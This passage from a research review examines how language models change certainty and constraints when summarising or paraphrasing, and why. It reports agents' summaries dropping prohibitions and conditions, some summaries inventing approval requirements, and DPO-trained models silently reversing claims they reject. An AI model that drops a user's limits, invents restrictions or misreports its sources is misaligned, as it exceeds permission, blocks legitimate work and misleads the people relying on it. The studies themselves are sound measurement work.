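In these studies, tentative claims tend to become firmer, while restrictions weaken or disappear. Deleting a qualifier can cause either change. Dropping "probably" from "the discount is probably approved" makes the claim firmer. If "delete these once I confirm" loses "once I confirm", the instruction allows deletion before the user has confirmed.

One possible explanation is that summaries keep whatever moves the task forward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that compactors prioritize objectives, the current state of the work and next steps. Hedges and prohibitions are reasons to pause, so a model summarizing for the next step might leave them out. The coding sessions fit this explanation well, since instructions like "build a login page" survived far more often than ones like "don't touch the database". This suggests that models mainly lose the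 instructions that restrain the work.

Other results fit this explanation less well. In the discount experiment, the first summaries nearly always kept the missing approval but lost the manager's uncertainty, even though the missing approval was at least as big an obstacle. The effect of placement is also hard to explain this way, because an instruction is no more useful to the task at the end of a conversation than at the beginning.

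Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested whether models drop limits because they treat them as background comments. Changing the label on the same text from "context" to "instructions" made no consistent difference to how well models kept the limits.

Summaries also sometimes add restrictions. Chu examined 2,138 summaries by two small open models and found 39 with a restriction that had no basis in the record, compared with 15 with an unsupported permission. In one case, the system had rejected an agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the summary misreported this as a need for approval. Added restrictions were rare, at 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries, but they would not occur if the models were only removing obstacles to the task.

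These invented restrictions seem to depend partly on the prompt. The original system prompt included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on a new set of tasks.

Claims don't always become firmer as they pass between agents, either. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) asked three models in turn whether Taiwanese officials should be removed in recall votes. Slanted comments shown only to the first model shifted its answer, but the shift was 54% smaller by the third model. Each model had the official evidence as well as the previous model's answer, so it didn't have to rely on that answer alone, whereas the agents in the discount experiment mostly had only each other's records.

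A matched pair of instructions could test the explanation directly, such as "book the venue before Friday" and "don't book the venue before Friday". Both set a limit, but only the second delays the booking, so models should drop it more often if their summaries tend to leave out whatever slows the task. Similarly, they should drop "probably" more often from "the venue is probably free", where losing it encourages booking, than from "the venue is probably taken", where losing it discourages booking. None of these studies made that comparison. If models dropped "probably" equally often from both sentences, a general tendency to delete hedges would be the better explanation.

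## Possible causes in training data and preference training

Researchers know more about how often models change a source's wording than about why. In sentence-rewriting experiments, Belem and colleagues found that random word choice, shorter outputs and the model's own opinion don't explain the general pattern. They suggest two other causes: writing conventions learned from training text, and later training on people's preferences. Their experiments don't establish either cause, and both could contribute.

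### People drop hedges too

A language model starts as a base model, which learns to write by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, most of it by people. That text probably includes many findings that someone retold more strongly than the original source did.

Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared articles in medical and other scientific journals with the press releases and news stories about them. The releases came from the Russell Group, an association of leading UK universities. Depending on the type of claim, 33% to 40% of the releases exaggerated the article. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the release had done so:

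| Type of exaggeration | News exaggerated, release did too (%) | News exaggerated, release did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 58 | 17 |
| Stronger claim of cause | 81 | 18 |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 86 | 10 |

Press releases from journals show a similar pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) reports that 80% of news stories on correlational studies used stronger causal wording than the journal article when the press release had done so, compared with 26% when it hadn't.

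These studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. They also measured advice, causation and scope, which overlap with certainty but are distinct from it. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020) suggests that most exaggeration is unintentional and comes from a wish to be clear, accessible and impactful. People who rate chatbot answers may well value the same qualities.

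Scientists also drop hedges when they cite one another. Among 50 citations of five hedged conclusions from ecology papers of the early 1980s, 18 (36%) stated the conclusion without a hedge. The share changed little over the next two decades. Some of the citing scientists may have had newer evidence that justified the firmer wording, but a model paraphrasing a single sentence has none.

If human text is the main cause, a base model should already drop hedges more often than it adds them. But imitating the average journalist probably doesn't fully explain the news results, because the models changed certainty far more often than journalists did.

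### How preference training could remove hedges

Developers usually train a base model on examples of good answers, then on preferences, which raters express by choosing between two answers to the same request. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers adjust the main model to produce answers that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

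Raters need only a slight dislike of hedges for this training to have a large effect. In the standard mathematical treatment, an ideally trained model chooses between two versions of an answer as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer that version)^(1/β)

The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a model writes a plain and a hedged version equally often, and raters choose the plain one 52% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds of the plain version become (52 ÷ 48)¹⁰, or about 2.2 to 1, so the trained model would write it about 69% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates this calculation.

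Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for such a preference in the data behind an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of strong certainty, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedges rather than liked strong certainty.

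The reward model showed a much clearer preference. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Raters may have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were worse, since people and models both have reason to hedge when they are guessing. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One Bias After Another* by comparing identical answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant one and several of the best available. All five preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%.

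Fein and colleagues reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activity for hedged and for direct answers, then removed that component before the model produced its score. Afterwards, the reward models still tended to favour direct answers on questions they got right, but favoured hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

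Plain statements scored higher than emphatic ones, so if preference training is causing the changes, models should mainly delete hedges, not add words like "proves". Gemini's change from "may be" to "is" fits this prediction, but its change from "we show" to "proves" does not. Belem and colleagues' main results don't count the two kinds of change separately.

Deleting a hedge may be enough to make a reader trust a claim. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a difficult question about a capital city. They chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time when its answer was plain or emphatic, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged.

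Most of this evidence concerns answers to questions, where a hedge describes how sure the answerer is. The preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined also included ratings of summaries, but the percentages above combine them with the other ratings. In a paraphrase, the hedge is part of the content to be preserved, so a reward model might penalize dropping it. Researchers could test this by giving a reward model a hedged sentence and two paraphrases that are identical except that one drops the hedge. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues report such a test.

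### Models before and after tuning

Comparing versions of one model from before and after preference training is the most direct way to test whether that training matters. Zhou and colleagues did this with three related models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When answering questions, the base model and the version trained on examples used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the version with preference training used more expressions of certainty.

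Newer models show a similar rise in confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's average confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

In that case, the base model had been underconfident, and tuning brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. On a broader set of academic questions, the tuned model's reported confidence was 91.8%, but its accuracy was 68.4%. The comparison measures the effect of tuning as a whole, not of preference training alone.

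#### A test with summaries

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how models at different stages of training restate claims. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, in which each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. In most pairs, one document made a claim the model would accept, the other made a conflicting claim it would reject, and the rest of the text was identical. The models summarised both documents, and a model judge checked whether each summary reported the claim as written.

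The main measure is the percentage of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the percentage for rejected ones. The gap grew sharply after DPO:

| Model | Gap after training on examples (points) | Gap after DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |

The changes also became harder to notice. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, Tulu-3 70B summarised 90.9% of the rejected claims faithfully before DPO and 36.3% after. The share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. The share that weakened it, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims", rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

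Safety training doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Zahraei and colleagues trained a model without safety data, training on the examples produced a gap of 8.7 points, and DPO added another 11.5 points.

This is good evidence that preference training can make a model misreport a source without saying so. But that effect probably doesn't explain why models drop "may" from a message about a reunion. The gap was close to zero on subjects where the models had no firm belief, and a model has no basis for doubting that forty people may come. The documents also stated their claims firmly, so they contained no hedges to drop.

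Researchers could run the missing test on the same models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, by giving them hedged sentences before and after DPO and counting how many hedges each version keeps. An increase in lost hedges after DPO would point to preference training, while similar losses at both stages would point to an earlier cause. Testing the original base model would be harder because base models don't reliably follow instructions. They usually need a few sample paraphrases, which could teach the model to keep or drop hedges.

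### When models add qualifications

Whether preference training favours confidence depends on what the raters or reward model prefer. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* found that recent GPT models often weaken scientific claims. The researchers asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%.

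How much caution the models added depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the original paragraphs contained. The models added the most when the prompt mentioned concerns a reviewer was likely to raise.

Two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10 when another model deleted only the qualifications. Some of the drop may be due to lost content, but two human annotators who had read the full papers agreed that 36 of the 60 qualifications they checked were redundant. A model trained on scores like these could learn to hedge more when criticism is likely. The researchers had no access to the training, so they can't tell whether this happened.

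Such training might help explain why GPT-5.4 weakened findings more often than it strengthened them when rewriting science news. But that task didn't mention reviewers, so the two results may have different causes.

#### Training a model to hedge

A small amount of further training can change how a model hedges. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each training question and measured how consistent the answers were. They then added a hedge to each answer, such as "possible" or "very likely", to match that consistency, and trained the model on the results.

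The best version of the method raised scores from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 means hedges are unrelated to the model's confidence and 1 means they match it perfectly. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points for the model tested most widely.

This method trains a model to express its own uncertainty, which could cause errors when the model restates a source. If the model has high confidence in a claim, it might replace the source's "possibly" with "certainly". Training for restatement would need examples that preserve the source's certainty, regardless of the model's confidence.

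### Writing conventions and default values

A model may also drop a qualifier because the kind of text it is writing rarely contains one. If so, changing only the requested style should change how often the model drops qualifiers. Belem and colleagues' results partly support this, because most of the bias towards certainty in the scientific tasks came from the request for a news sentence.

The radiology results are harder to explain by training data. Belem and colleagues note that radiology reports have established conventions for expressing degrees of uncertainty, so a model that had learned those conventions should keep the hedges. Most of the models still made radiology sentences more certain more often than they made them less certain.

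Tuning may also affect which conventions a model follows, so this explanation isn't fully separate from preference training. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models differed more from human writers in grammar and rhetoric than base models did. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the variation in human writing. Both papers compare style broadly, so they don't show which models keep more hedges.

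Notes about a user have conventions too, such as the plain present tense. But these conventions can't be the only reason models drop time phrases, because DeepSeek and Gemini dropped very different numbers of them when writing notes with the same memory software. To test the effect of format, researchers could ask one model to record the same fact as a profile entry and as a sentence in an email. If the model dropped "at the moment" only from the profile entry, the convention would be the likely cause. Panthi and colleagues' main experiment doesn't allow this comparison because it used only notes.

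When a word gives no exact number, a model might choose a middle value or a familiar round one. In Tabach's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5's choice of 50% for "slightly more" fits both explanations, because 50% is a round number and the middle of the full range. Researchers could separate them by limiting the share to between 0% and 70%, which would make the middle 35%. If the model still chose 50%, a habit of using that number would be a more likely explanation than a preference for the middle.
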